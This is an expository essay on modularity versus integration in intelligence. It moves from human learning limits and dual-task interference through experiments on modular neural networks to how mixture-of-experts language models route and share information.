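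In a simple model, an inventor who masters an area of breadth b in a field of depth D must learn an amount b × D, where depth is how much knowledge lies behind each part of the field. If one field required much more study than another for the same expected income, people would choose the other, so in equilibrium inventors in every field learn roughly the same amount. Breadth is therefore inversely proportional to depth, and an inventor in a field twice as deep masters an area half as wide.

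The evidence on age is weaker than the evidence on teams. Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample. He also counted only first patents between the ages of 25 and 35, because his records didn't go back far enough to identify the first patents of older people. Teams, by contrast, grew in all 36 categories. Cheaper communication could explain part of this growth, but it would less easily explain why people working alone changed fields less often. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay critical of the theory, acknowledges similar trends in research, where journal authors are getting older and their teams are getting larger.

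The theory assumes only that people are born knowing little, learn at a limited rate and eventually die, so it holds however the brain is organised. Even a person with a perfectly integrated mind would have to choose between breadth and depth. But when people specialise, the facts inventors need are divided among several people, as they were for the shelter committee.

### Can a brain run out of room?

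A skill needs brain tissue as well as time. London taxi drivers are a good test of whether one skill can crowd out others, because they have to memorise about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station to get a licence. This usually takes three to four years.

Woollett and Maguire (2011) studied 79 trainee London taxi drivers and 31 other men in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*. At the start, the trainees who would later qualify did not differ from the rest in memory, IQ or brain structure. Of the trainees who returned for testing three to four years later, 39 had qualified and 20 had not. Those who had qualified had gained grey matter at the back of the hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory and navigation. The other trainees and the control group showed no such change.

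The successful trainees studied for about 35 hours a week, compared with about 17 for the unsuccessful ones. Over their whole training, they studied for roughly 5,800 hours, compared with 2,600. Most of those who gave up blamed the time, the expense or family obligations, and very few said the memorising was too hard, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

Newly qualified drivers were better than the control group at judging which London landmarks were closer together, but worse at remembering a complicated figure after half an hour. Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, had already found something similar when they compared 20 experienced drivers with 20 other men. When recalling a figure, the drivers scored 19.7 out of 36 and the others scored 24.9. The drivers also needed an average of four attempts to learn the positions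 of 16 objects on a table, while the others needed three. But the two groups did equally well on tests of working memory, planning, and memory for faces and stories.

It isn't clear that lack of space caused these problems. Drivers who did worse on the memory tests did not have less grey matter in the hippocampus, and those who had driven for longer did not do worse. The 2009 study found a deficit with one type of figure but no significant difference with another, which then revealed a deficit in the 2011 study. In 2009, Woollett and Maguire suggested, as only one possible explanation, that storing so much information might push the hippocampus close to its limits. Results from retired drivers hint that the changes may reverse once people stop using the skill.

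Expertise in one city can even help with learning another. According to *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (2010), taxi drivers learned their way around an unfamiliar town better than other people did, but had more trouble with a new district that they had to fit into their existing knowledge of London. Their difficulty therefore seems to be with adding to what they already know, rather than with learning new places in general.

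The brain can also reuse tissue for new purposes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to produce a region for reading. Yet in people who can read, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responds strongly to written words. For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, including 10 who couldn't read and 22 who had learned to read as adults. The better people read, the more strongly this patch responded to text. Its response to faces was slightly weaker in readers, which suggests that the two uses compete to some extent.

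The visual cortex of blind people can change its function more completely. In people who lost their sight early in life, it becomes active when they read Braille. When Leonardo Cohen and colleagues briefly disrupted this region with magnetic pulses (*Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans*, 1997), blind readers made mistakes with Braille letters, but the pulses had no such effect on sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. One woman, blind from birth, lost her ability to read Braille after strokes damaged the region on both sides.

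The brain's division into specialised regions is thus partly a result of what people learn, and it gets harder to change with age. In a later study by Cohen's group, people who became blind after about the age of 14 did not seem to use the visual cortex for Braille in this way. An adult who takes up a new profession has to learn it mostly with brain regions that already have other uses. The taxi drivers show that this is possible, with some loss in closely related abilities.

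### Why can people do only one thing at a time?

However much people have learned, they can use only a little of it at once. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and presses one of two keys depending on its pitch, then sees a letter and says its name. If the letter appears a second after the tone, the two tasks don't interfere. If it appears almost immediately, the participant is slow to name it. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

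Harold Pashler's influential explanation is that people can perceive two things at once and carry out two movements at once, but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds of perception, 200 of choosing and 100 of movement, or 400 when done alone, and the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone.

The participant recognises the letter at 150 milliseconds but is still choosing a key until 300, and cannot start choosing a word until then. They choose the word by 500 and finish saying it at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared, instead of the usual 400. If the letter had appeared 10 milliseconds earlier, they would still have finished at 600, so the reaction time would have been 10 milliseconds longer. Real reaction times follow roughly this pattern when the interval is short.

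The limit is less rigid than this model implies. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Eric Schumacher and colleagues found that some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay after several sessions of practice. In a 1972 experiment by Alan Allport and colleagues, skilled pianists could play unfamiliar music from a score while repeating speech aloud. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes two explanations for why some combinations of tasks are much harder than others. All tasks may need the same central mechanism, or particular tasks may compete for the same local parts.

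*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second across very different tasks. For example, a fast typist produces about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

Information rates are of the same order of magnitude in less ordinary skills. The Transmitter reports that in January 2023 the teenager Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, a record at the time. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. Including the time he spent memorising the cube, his rate was about 5 bits per second.

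The senses take in about a billion bits per second, 100 million times the 10 bits per second of human thought. Zheng and Meister regard this difference as unexplained. Part of the puzzle is that people can't follow many trains of thought at once. Meister told Scientific American that the difference would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second. Even then, the rate of sensory input would be 100,000 times the combined rate of those thoughts.

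*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the result of a task. If a typist presses a key slightly harder or blinks between letters, the text stays the same, so these movements add nothing to the total. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but thinks that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). In a published reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), he and Andrew Pruszynski argued against applying the figure to the whole brain.

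For the same reason, we can infer little from the figure about how much information the parts of a brain exchange. A chess program may examine 100 million positions before choosing one of 30 legal moves, a choice that carries only about five bits. A low rate of output is compatible with either a lot of internal communication or very little.

Being able to do only one thing at a time limits how many skills a person can have mainly because it limits practice. Nobody can practise the cello and learn surgery in the same hour, so each new skill takes up part of a limited lifetime. The limit doesn't directly prevent someone from having both skills, since they could perform surgery well on Mondays and play the cello well on Tuesdays.

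### Shared parts and separate parts

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues have proposed why brains might have this limit. In their models, a network learns faster if its tasks share parts, but those tasks then interfere with each other.

In a small example, a network has two inputs, the colour of a light and the pitch of a tone, and two outputs, speech and a key press. It has to learn to report either input through either output, which makes four tasks. The correct answer is "one" for a red light or a high tone, and "two" for a green light or a low tone. Inside the network, +1 stands for "one" and −1 for "two".

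In the shared design, one group of units recognises colours and another recognises pitches. Each group connects to both outputs. The instruction "say the colour" switches on the colour group and the speech output. If the light is red, the colour group sends +1, and the network says "one". All four tasks work this way as long as the network does one at a time.

Now the network has to say the colour and press a key for the pitch, and it receives a red light and a low tone. Both groups and both outputs are on. The colour group sends +1 to both outputs, and the pitch group sends −1 to both. Each output receives

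(+1) + (−1) = 0,

so the network has no answer. The opposite request, to say the pitch and press a key for the colour, switches on exactly the same groups and outputs, so the network can't even tell the two requests apart. It gets both answers right only when the colour and the pitch happen to call for the same one.

The separate design has four groups, one for each task, and each connects to only one output. To say the colour and press a key for the pitch, the network switches on the two groups for those tasks. Speech receives +1 and the key press receives −1, both correct.

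Separate groups take longer to train. Suppose a group needs 1,000 examples to learn to recognise its input, and each connection to an output needs another 100. The shared design needs 2 × 1,000 + 4 × 100 = 2,400 examples, while the separate design needs 4 × 1,000 + 4 × 100 = 4,400. The gap widens with more tasks. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the shared design has ten groups and the separate design has a hundred, but it can do up to ten tasks at once.

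The shared design also generalises better. If its shared group learns to distinguish orange from red while naming colours, it can also use this distinction for pressing keys. In the separate design, the group for pressing keys has to learn the distinction from scratch.

*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports that the type of training determines which design a network develops. Networks trained on one task at a time learn shared representations, because nothing penalises the overlap. Networks trained to perform several tasks at once make errors when the tasks interfere, so they learn separate representations. The same pattern appeared in deep networks with more complex tasks. This could also explain why Schumacher's participants improved after practising two tasks together, though results from artificial networks don't prove that the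 same change happened in their brains.

Which design is better depends partly on how long the system will be in use. Suppose that training takes one step per example, and that once trained, the shared design does one task per step and the separate design does two. After T steps, including training, the shared design has completed T − 2,400 tasks and the separate design 2 × (T − 4,400). These totals are equal at T = 6,400. A system that will run for fewer steps than that should use the shared design, even though it can then do only one task at a time. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* treats the choice as this kind of problem, in which the better design depends on what the environment demands.

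In this model, people can't do several things at once because their tasks share too many representations. If modular organisation were the cause, one would expect the opposite. Separating the tasks more would let people do more of them at once, but each skill would take longer to learn, so a person might learn fewer in a lifetime. A larger brain would not necessarily solve the problem. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, the number of tasks that a network can do at once depends surprisingly little on its size if the tasks share representations.

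It is still uncertain whether the model explains the human limit, because a central mechanism that handles one choice at a time would produce much the same delays in simple experiments. The model explains the pianists more easily than that mechanism does, since reading music and repeating speech use different inputs and outputs.

### Does ability in one area cost ability in another?

Scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively, which is the pattern behind g. If every brain instead had the same fixed amount of ability to distribute, people who were good at one thing would tend to be worse at others. For example, if everyone divided 100 points at random among five abilities, the correlation between any two abilities would be −0.25.

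This rules out a simple trade-off in which being gifted in one subject usually makes a person worse at another. Sala and colleagues note that some people excel in several fields, which they attribute to faster learning rather than transfer between the fields. A person who learns twice as fast can learn twice as much in the same time, in any subjects.

Each person could still have to give up some skills to gain others. Wealthier homes may have both larger kitchens and larger bedrooms, but in a house of a given size, a bigger kitchen leaves less room for bedrooms. Differences in learning speed between people could hide the trade-off between skills in the same way. Most cognitive tests also measure abilities that few people have practised for thousands of hours, so the tests don't show what other skills people might give up to practise that much.

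Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative about such trade-offs. Becoming a taxi driver took thousands of hours that the trainees could have spent on something else. The loss of existing ability was small by comparison and affected a few kinds of memory. As far as the tests could show, the drivers' general intelligence remained about the same as that of other men.

### Which limits come from modular organisation?

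We can sort these limits by imagining that only one thing about a person changes. If becoming an expert takes ten years, someone with a 40-year working life can master at most four unrelated professions. They would have time for a hundred if their working life lasted 1,000 years, or if they learned 25 times as fast over the same 40 years. Neither change requires different connections between the parts of the brain.

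A long life would not remove every limit, because people forget what they don't use. If staying sharp in each profession took two hours of practice a week, a person with 50 hours a week could keep up only 25 professions, however long they lived. The brain would presumably run out of storage at some point too, but nobody knows how many skills that would take. Both are limits of memory and size, and would affect an integrated brain as much as a modular one.

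Modular organisation is a better explanation for some narrower failures. Gick and Holyoak's students had read the story that contained the solution and still needed a hint to use it, so they failed to integrate what they knew. The taxi drivers may be another case. If the hippocampus handles certain kinds of memory and is close to its limit, spare capacity elsewhere in the brain may be of little use. This would be a drawback of specialisation, although the evidence that the hippocampus fills up is weak.

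The fact that one person can't be good at everything is poor evidence that a system made of specialised parts can't be broadly intelligent. People are limited mostly because they learn slowly and have little time, and a machine need not share either limit. People may be unable to do several things at once because different tasks use the same parts, but this sharing also helps them learn enough different things in one lifetime.

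## Do neural networks learn better when they are divided into modules?

Researchers can choose how an artificial neural network is connected, train a divided and an undivided version on the same kind of examples, and see which does better. They can also invent the task, so they know the right way to divide the task into parts. Studies of human brains have to compare people who differ in many ways at once, because nobody can repeat a person's development with different brain connections.

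### Is it enough to provide the modules?

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, ran a large test of this kind. In their simplest task, a network receives two numbers and a label for the rule that applies. Each rule has its own two constants, multiplies each number by one of them, and adds the results. For example, if rule 3 is "half the first number minus twice the second", then the numbers 2 and 5 should give −9. The network has to work out the constants from examples. Harder versions used sequences of ten items, each with its own rule.

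The researchers compared four designs with roughly the same number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The monolithic design is one undivided network. The modular design has one module for each rule. Every module sees the whole input and produces an answer y and a weight p, and the final answer is

ŷ = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + p_R y_R,

where R is the number of modules and the weights add up to 1. The label-routed design is the same except that the weights depend only on the label, so the two numbers can't distract it. In the correctly assigned design, the researchers set the weights themselves. Module 3 has a weight of 1 when the label is "rule 3", and all other modules have a weight of 0.

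The researchers trained about 20,000 networks of five different sizes on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The correctly assigned design performed best in most comparisons and learned faster, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular design generally beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly. With only a few rules, the monolithic design did about as well and sometimes better. The results were similar when the networks were tested on larger numbers or longer sequences than they had been trained on.

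Mittal and colleagues prove that a large enough monolithic network can compute anything the other three designs can, by showing that each design is a restricted version of the one before it. The correct assignment therefore makes good answers easier to find without making new ones possible. The experiment compares how well the designs perform with equal resources, not the best they could ever do. It also doesn't test narrow channels, because every module sees the whole input, as if each member of the shelter committee had all eleven facts.

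### Why doesn't training find the right division?

Researchers usually train a modular network end to end, which means that they adjust all its parts together to reduce the error in the final answer. Two things went wrong when Mittal and colleagues did this. Some modules did almost nothing while others handled several rules, which the researchers call collapse. One of their measures of collapse is

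1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module).

With four modules, the score is 0 if each does a quarter of the work, 0.8 if the least-used module does 5%, and 1 if any module does nothing. Collapse got worse as the number of rules increased.

The formula for the final answer suggests how collapse can start. Each module receives a correction proportional to its weight, so a module with a weight of 0.9 gets a correction nine times as strong as one with a weight of 0.1. A module that happens to start slightly better may gain weight, learn more from each example and gain still more weight, while the others hardly change.

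The other problem was that modules in regular use often failed to specialise in one rule. Suppose rule 1 is x₁ + x₂ and rule 2 is x₁ − x₂, but module A has learned x₁ + 3x₂ and module B has learned x₁ − 3x₂. With weights of two thirds for A and one third for B, the network gives

⅔(x₁ + 3x₂) + ⅓(x₁ − 3x₂) = x₁ + x₂,

which is rule 1. Swapping the weights gives rule 2. The network always answers correctly, although neither module has learned either rule. Training only reduces errors, and here there are none left to reduce. But an engineer who took module A out and used it for rule 1 in another system would get wrong answers.

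A common remedy for collapse is to penalise uneven use of the modules. This doesn't guarantee specialisation, since assigning examples at random also uses all modules equally. *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) notes that balancing the load can hinder specialisation, perhaps because real tasks don't divide evenly. If 70% of the examples need the same skill, equal use forces several modules to learn it.

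A penalty that directly encourages specialisation can work better. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* uses a penalty on shared information. Without this penalty, the network's two groups of neurons mixed two memories that the task kept independent.

Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each design, so tuning them might narrow the gap between the learned and the correct division. They also always provided exactly as many modules as there were rules, but a designer with a real task doesn't know the right number.

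### How much training data can modules save?

Suppose an answer depends on ten inputs, each with ten possible values. A complete table of answers would have ten billion entries. But if the answer is the sum of ten contributions, one from each input, ten tables with a total of 100 entries are enough. A network that already has this structure should need far fewer examples.

In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) concluded from a simplified model of learning that modular networks can need fewer training examples than undivided ones. The number of examples that an undivided network needs in this model grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For a modular network, they conclude that it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, provided that the task is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few combinations of the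 inputs.

Their proof shows slightly less than this. It assumes that the number of parameters exceeds a threshold that grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, and the dimension-free result holds only when there are more training values than parameters. The data must therefore still grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions, though proportional growth would require far less data than exponential growth.

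In practice, dividing a network into modules did not always help. In one experiment, the correct answer was a sum of waves, and each wave depended on a different hidden direction in the space of inputs. With ordinary training, modular networks needed more examples than undivided networks did. The modules had the right form, but training did not reliably find the right directions.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before the main training. For each module, they searched for the direction that let the network fit the data with the smallest parameters. The data follow a simpler curve when viewed from the right direction, so fitting them takes smaller parameters than it would from a wrong one. Modular networks that started from these directions needed less data than either alternative, though the amount still grew with the number of dimensions.

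The results were different when each wave depended on the distance from a hidden point. The average error was 1.30 for undivided networks, 0.56 for ordinary modular ones and 0.39 for modular ones with the extra step. The difference between the two modular versions is uncertain because it is about as large as its standard error over five runs.

In another task, networks had to classify six small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships. They trained on a million examples and were tested only on combinations of classes that had not appeared in training. Undivided networks got 42.6% of the pictures right, ordinary modular ones 45.3%, and those with the extra step 49.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

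All the modules in this experiment had identical parameters, so they were copies of one picture recogniser, not specialists. An undivided network has to learn what a cat looks like separately in each of the six positions, while the copies learn it once. The improvement is therefore better evidence for reusing a module than for having different ones. All the networks also received the pixels as one long list, without their arrangement in the picture. Ordinary image networks use that arrangement and recognise well over 90% of these pictures, so the undivided network in this comparison was a weak one.

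The extra step also needed fairly clean data. When the researchers added strong noise to the training pictures, both modular versions scored 34.7%, compared with 31.8% for the undivided network.

### Can modules handle new combinations?

A café charges $7 for soup and tea, $8 for soup and coffee, and $12 for pie and tea. If each bill is the price of the food plus the price of the drink, pie and coffee must cost $13. A network that adds the outputs of a food module and a drink module will give this answer once it fits the first three bills. An undivided network could fit the same three bills and give almost any answer for pie and coffee.

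*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tested a similar idea on functions of two numbers with the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)].

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ each transform one number, and χ transforms the sum of the results. The experiment compared a fully connected network, a network with a narrow middle layer, and a modular network that processed the two numbers separately before combining them. Any of these designs can represent such a function if it is large enough. The modular network's separate channels let it generalise far outside the range of its training examples.

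The network's modules had also learned the right parts of the computation. One of the test functions was bell-shaped, and it can be computed by squaring each number, adding the squares and transforming the sum. Each module's output was a quadratic function of its own input. In this case, the researchers had built the correct division into the network by giving each module only one of the numbers.

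A network that has to find its own modules needs more than the right answers to its training questions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) develops a theory of how this works in language models that solve problems in several steps. It separates two questions: whether training can recover the underlying skills and the way information passes between them, and whether the recovered pieces work in new combinations. A recovered skill can work wherever its prerequisites are met, but a mixture of several skills remains tied to the situations in which the model learned it. Module A, which computed x₁ + 3x₂, was such a mixture. The theory gives conditions under which training can recover the skills, but not how often real training meets those conditions.

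In *Block-Operations*, Dietz and Klakow (2024) explored the hypothesis that networks handle new combinations poorly because they struggle to learn where to send information. They divided a network's internal signals into equal blocks and added a component that encourages the network to move or change whole blocks. On both an artificial and a more realistic task, this network learned the underlying process, while ordinary networks, including transformers, learned only approximations. The result suggests that a designer can improve generalisation without deciding in advance what each module should do.

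### Do narrow channels create specialists?

The experiments so far gave modules separate inputs or roles. In the pairs of digit-reading networks that Béna and Goodman tested, removing most of the connections between the two networks was rarely enough on its own to make them specialise.

In an earlier version of the experiment, each half had 100 neurons, so there were 10,000 possible links from one half to the other. On two of the three measures, Béna and Goodman found that specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 100 of these links remained. Even a few hundred links were apparently enough for each half to take on some of the other's work.

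In the later version, accuracy increased with the number of links between the halves. But each extra link also adds a parameter, so this doesn't show that a network with fewer links performs worse when the total number of parameters is the same. A fairer test would give the sparsely linked version more neurons to make up the difference.

A shortage of resources did encourage specialisation. When both halves received both digits, they specialised mainly if each half was too small to recognise both. This resembles the evolved networks that became modular when connections were penalised, although here having few neurons mattered as well as having few links.

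The inputs also had to differ enough for a division to be useful. Specialisation fell when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then helped to identify the other. It rose when the halves received letters from two separate sets. Béna and Goodman expect it to rise too when the inputs come from different senses, such as sight and hearing, because skill at interpreting one is less useful for the other.

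### Should images and text meet early or late?

AI models that handle both images and text provide a more realistic test. Engineers often connect a language model to a separately trained vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a set of numbers. In this arrangement, called late fusion, the encoder processes the image before the model combines it with the text. In early fusion, a single network processes small patches of the image and pieces of the text together from its first layer.

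In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to compare these and other designs. They trained all parts of each model together from the start, so that late fusion would not benefit from a pretrained encoder. The models had 0.3 billion to 4 billion active parameters and learned from captioned images, web documents that mix images with text, and plain text.

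To compare the designs, the researchers measured how the error in predicting unseen material fell as they spent more computation C on training. The error was proportional to

C^−0.0492 for early fusion and C^−0.0494 for late fusion.

Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the error by about 11% in both designs. Even with 1,000 times as much, the difference between these two exponents would change the relative error by only about 0.1%. Early fusion had a slight advantage in small models, but this advantage disappeared as the models grew.

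Late-fusion models, which use a separate encoder for images, were about as accurate as early-fusion models, but they were somewhat slower to train and needed more memory. With ten times as much computation, the best model size grows by a factor of about 3.4 for early fusion and 4.3 for late fusion.

This is only weak evidence about loosely connected systems, because the vision encoder passed on a detailed description of the image and the researchers trained it together with the rest of the model. The test shows that it matters little whether the two streams are combined in the first layer or later, as long as plenty of information can pass between them. Engineers often build such systems with encoders trained without any text, and the test doesn't show how well those work.

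Shukor and colleagues also tried early-fusion models with a mixture of experts. With the same amount of compute at inference, these models had clearly lower error than ordinary ones. A version that learned its own routing consistently did better than one with a fixed rule that sent image patches to some experts and text to others. The experts in the learned version also came to specialise in images or text, but mostly in the first and last layers. Separating images from text thus seems more useful at the beginning and end of processing than in the middle.

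### When does a division get in the way?

Mittal and colleagues' networks did better when the researchers assigned the modules themselves, while Shukor and colleagues' model did better when it learned the assignment. This is probably because Mittal and colleagues had invented the rules, so their assignment was certain to be right. Nobody knows the right division for pictures and words. A photograph of a red bus and a sentence about one share some content, and a fixed assignment that always separates them makes different experts learn that content twice.

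Dividing a network can also leave each part with too little to learn from. In Mittal's simplest task, training used 256 new examples at each of 100,000 steps, about 25.6 million in total. Even with 32 rules, each module in the correctly assigned design received about 800,000 examples. With only 3,200 examples in total, each would have received 100. An undivided network can use all the examples to learn whatever the rules have in common. According to *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining*, learning many categories helps prevent a network that sorts inputs into categories from memorising accidental details of its training examples. A specialist that learns only a few categories loses some of this protection.

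More data can't help if the division rules out the correct answer. Suppose the café starts taking $2 off pie with coffee, so that bill is $11 instead of $13. The network that adds one price for food and one for drinks can no longer get all four bills right. The predictions with the least squared error are $7.50 for either bill with soup and $11.50 for either bill with pie, and each bill is off by 50 cents.

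Larger modules or longer training would not raise this limit, which arises because the food and drink modules cannot communicate at all before the final sum. If the food module could send a single bit indicating whether the customer ordered pie, the drink module could reduce the price of coffee by $2, and every bill would be correct.

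## Are today's language models modular or integrated inside?

In most of those experiments, researchers decided how to divide a small network and then trained it on a few tasks. Large language models are better evidence about general intelligence, because a single model can write code, translate and answer medical questions. Engineers build some divisions into these models, and training produces others.

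### A shared vector for each token

A language model reads text as tokens and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a shared memory that every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector records little more than which token it belongs to. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and the model uses the final version to score every token that could come next.

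A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. In "The trumpet doesn't fit in the case because it is too", for example, attention can bring information about the trumpet and the case to the word "too", and later layers can use that information to predict "big".

Each layer of a transformer adds to a shared vector that every later layer can use, which is close to the opposite of encapsulation in Fodor's sense.

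### Experts that pool their results at every layer

In a mixture of experts, the experts are parallel feed-forward networks that replace the single one in a layer. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard formula for routing tokens to them. The router computes a score h for each expert from the token's vector x, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / [exp(h₁) + exp(h₂) + … + exp(h_E)],

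where E is the number of experts. It keeps only the experts with the largest weights, and the layer's output is

y = sum over the chosen experts of gᵢ × (output of expert i).

With three experts and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the router keeps only the top two experts, the third does not run, and the output is 0.67 times the first expert's result plus 0.24 times the second's.

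DeepSeek (2026) published the configuration of a large open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It has 61 layers, and each contains 384 experts, of which the router picks six per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for any one token. (DeepSeek's router computes its scores with a slightly different formula, and in the first three layers a fixed rule based on the token picks the experts.)

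The experts are separate parts, but they are strongly coupled. Those in the same layer have separate parameters and can't exchange information while they run. But each runs for only one layer, after which the model adds the results to the token's vector, and every expert in the next layer that receives the token reads the sum. This happens 61 times per token. If the shelter committee worked this way, its members would all write on one sheet of paper after every step of their reasoning, instead of passing notes.

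### What do the experts specialise in?

The name "mixture of experts" suggests that one expert handles medicine and another law. Lasy and colleagues tested this on two open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector down into recognisable features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups.

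On average, an expert's 20 features fell into about 11 different groups. If each expert handled one narrow subject, its features would all fall into one group, and if features were assigned at random, they would fall into about 17. The experts therefore have some theme, but each also serves many unrelated purposes. This doesn't rule out experts that specialize in broad subjects, because a subject such as medicine could cover several of the 50 groups.

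Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why a single expert handles unrelated subjects. The first is that such subjects rarely come up together, so an expert that handles both Python loops and French recipes seldom has to process them at once. The second is that training usually penalizes the router for using experts unevenly. If a batch of training text is mostly medical, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading the medical text among all the experts.

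Some experts have much narrower functions. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the late layers of one open model mainly perform small, precise operations, such as closing a bracket in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They may do this whatever the text's subject.

Specialization by subject is easier to find in single neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six open models by how much they contributed while the model processed chat, mathematics, medicine, code or Chinese text, and kept the top 6.25% for each. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance.

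Most experts contain neurons for several subjects, in unequal proportions. Between 13% and 23% of experts held most of the neurons that served only a particular subject, and the router sent them more text on that subject. This helps explain why some earlier studies reported subject experts and others did not. The neurons also specialise by type of task. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary text from the same category shared only about 35% of their top neurons, much less than two samples in the same format shared.

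### Do more experts improve memory or reasoning?

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, uses only some. A sparse model can therefore store much more with the same computation per token. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) concluded that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of total size from that of computation per token. Memorisation improved as total parameters increased. Reasoning depended more on computation, and among models that predicted their training text equally well, those that did more computation per token reasoned better. Reasoning was also best at a certain ratio of training tokens to parameters, so adding experts without adding data may eventually stop improving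 it.

DeepSeek's own models show a similar pattern. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. Before the final stages of training, it scored 30.1% on a factual recall test, compared with 55.2% for V4-Pro. After training, Flash did about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks when it could write out more reasoning before answering.

This is weak evidence about experts themselves, because both models are sparse and Pro also uses nearly four times as many parameters per token. Both were trained on almost the same amount of text, so Flash had about 113 training tokens per parameter and Pro about 21, which may have helped Flash with reasoning. Total size alone doesn't determine memory, since an older DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters scored 28.3% on the factual test, slightly less than the much smaller Flash.

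Whether sparse models are at a disadvantage depends on whether they are compared with dense models of equal size or equal computation per token. A dense model with the same total number of parameters does far more computation per token, and one that does the same computation has far fewer parameters. Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that when sparse models reason worse, it is because they do too little computation per token, and do not point to poor communication between the experts.

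### How wide are the channels?

In V4-Pro, the vector that a layer reads contains 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a common level of precision, it can carry

7,168 × 16 = 114,688 bits.

The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so choosing one token conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). The vector's capacity is about 6,700 times as large. DeepSeek widened the residual stream to hold four such vectors per token, but each layer still takes in and produces 7,168 numbers.

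These figures describe nominal capacity, not the information the model uses, so the real ratio could be far from 6,700. Many of the numbers in a vector vary together, and small differences between them may not affect later layers. A token also usually conveys less than 17 bits, because the surrounding text makes some tokens much more likely than others.

A transformer also has a narrow channel of its own. While it processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result that first appears in layer 60 can't go back to layer 5. The model can pass the result to its early layers by writing it as a token and reading it back, but Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a significant bandwidth constraint. Attention makes the constraint less severe, since the upper layers can fetch what the layers below them computed for earlier tokens. Two models that communicate only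 in text can't fetch each other's internal vectors, though engineers can also build agents that exchange them.

V4-Pro has limited access to earlier tokens in long texts. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention. One compresses earlier text by a factor of 4 and reads only 1,024 of the resulting entries, while the other compresses it by a factor of 128 and reads all of them. Both also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. In a million-token document, the first kind reads about 0.4% of its compressed entries, and the second reads about 7,800 entries, each a very brief summary of part of the text. A detail in the model's context may therefore be unavailable at some steps.

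### Does training produce separate systems for language and reasoning?

Specialised parts can also form in dense models, which have no experts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

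Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by how sensitive the model's answer was to that activity. A neuron scored high only if its activity differed between the problems and also affected the answer.

Among the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, the average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by no more than about 0.1%, so even the most important neurons for different domains are not completely separate.

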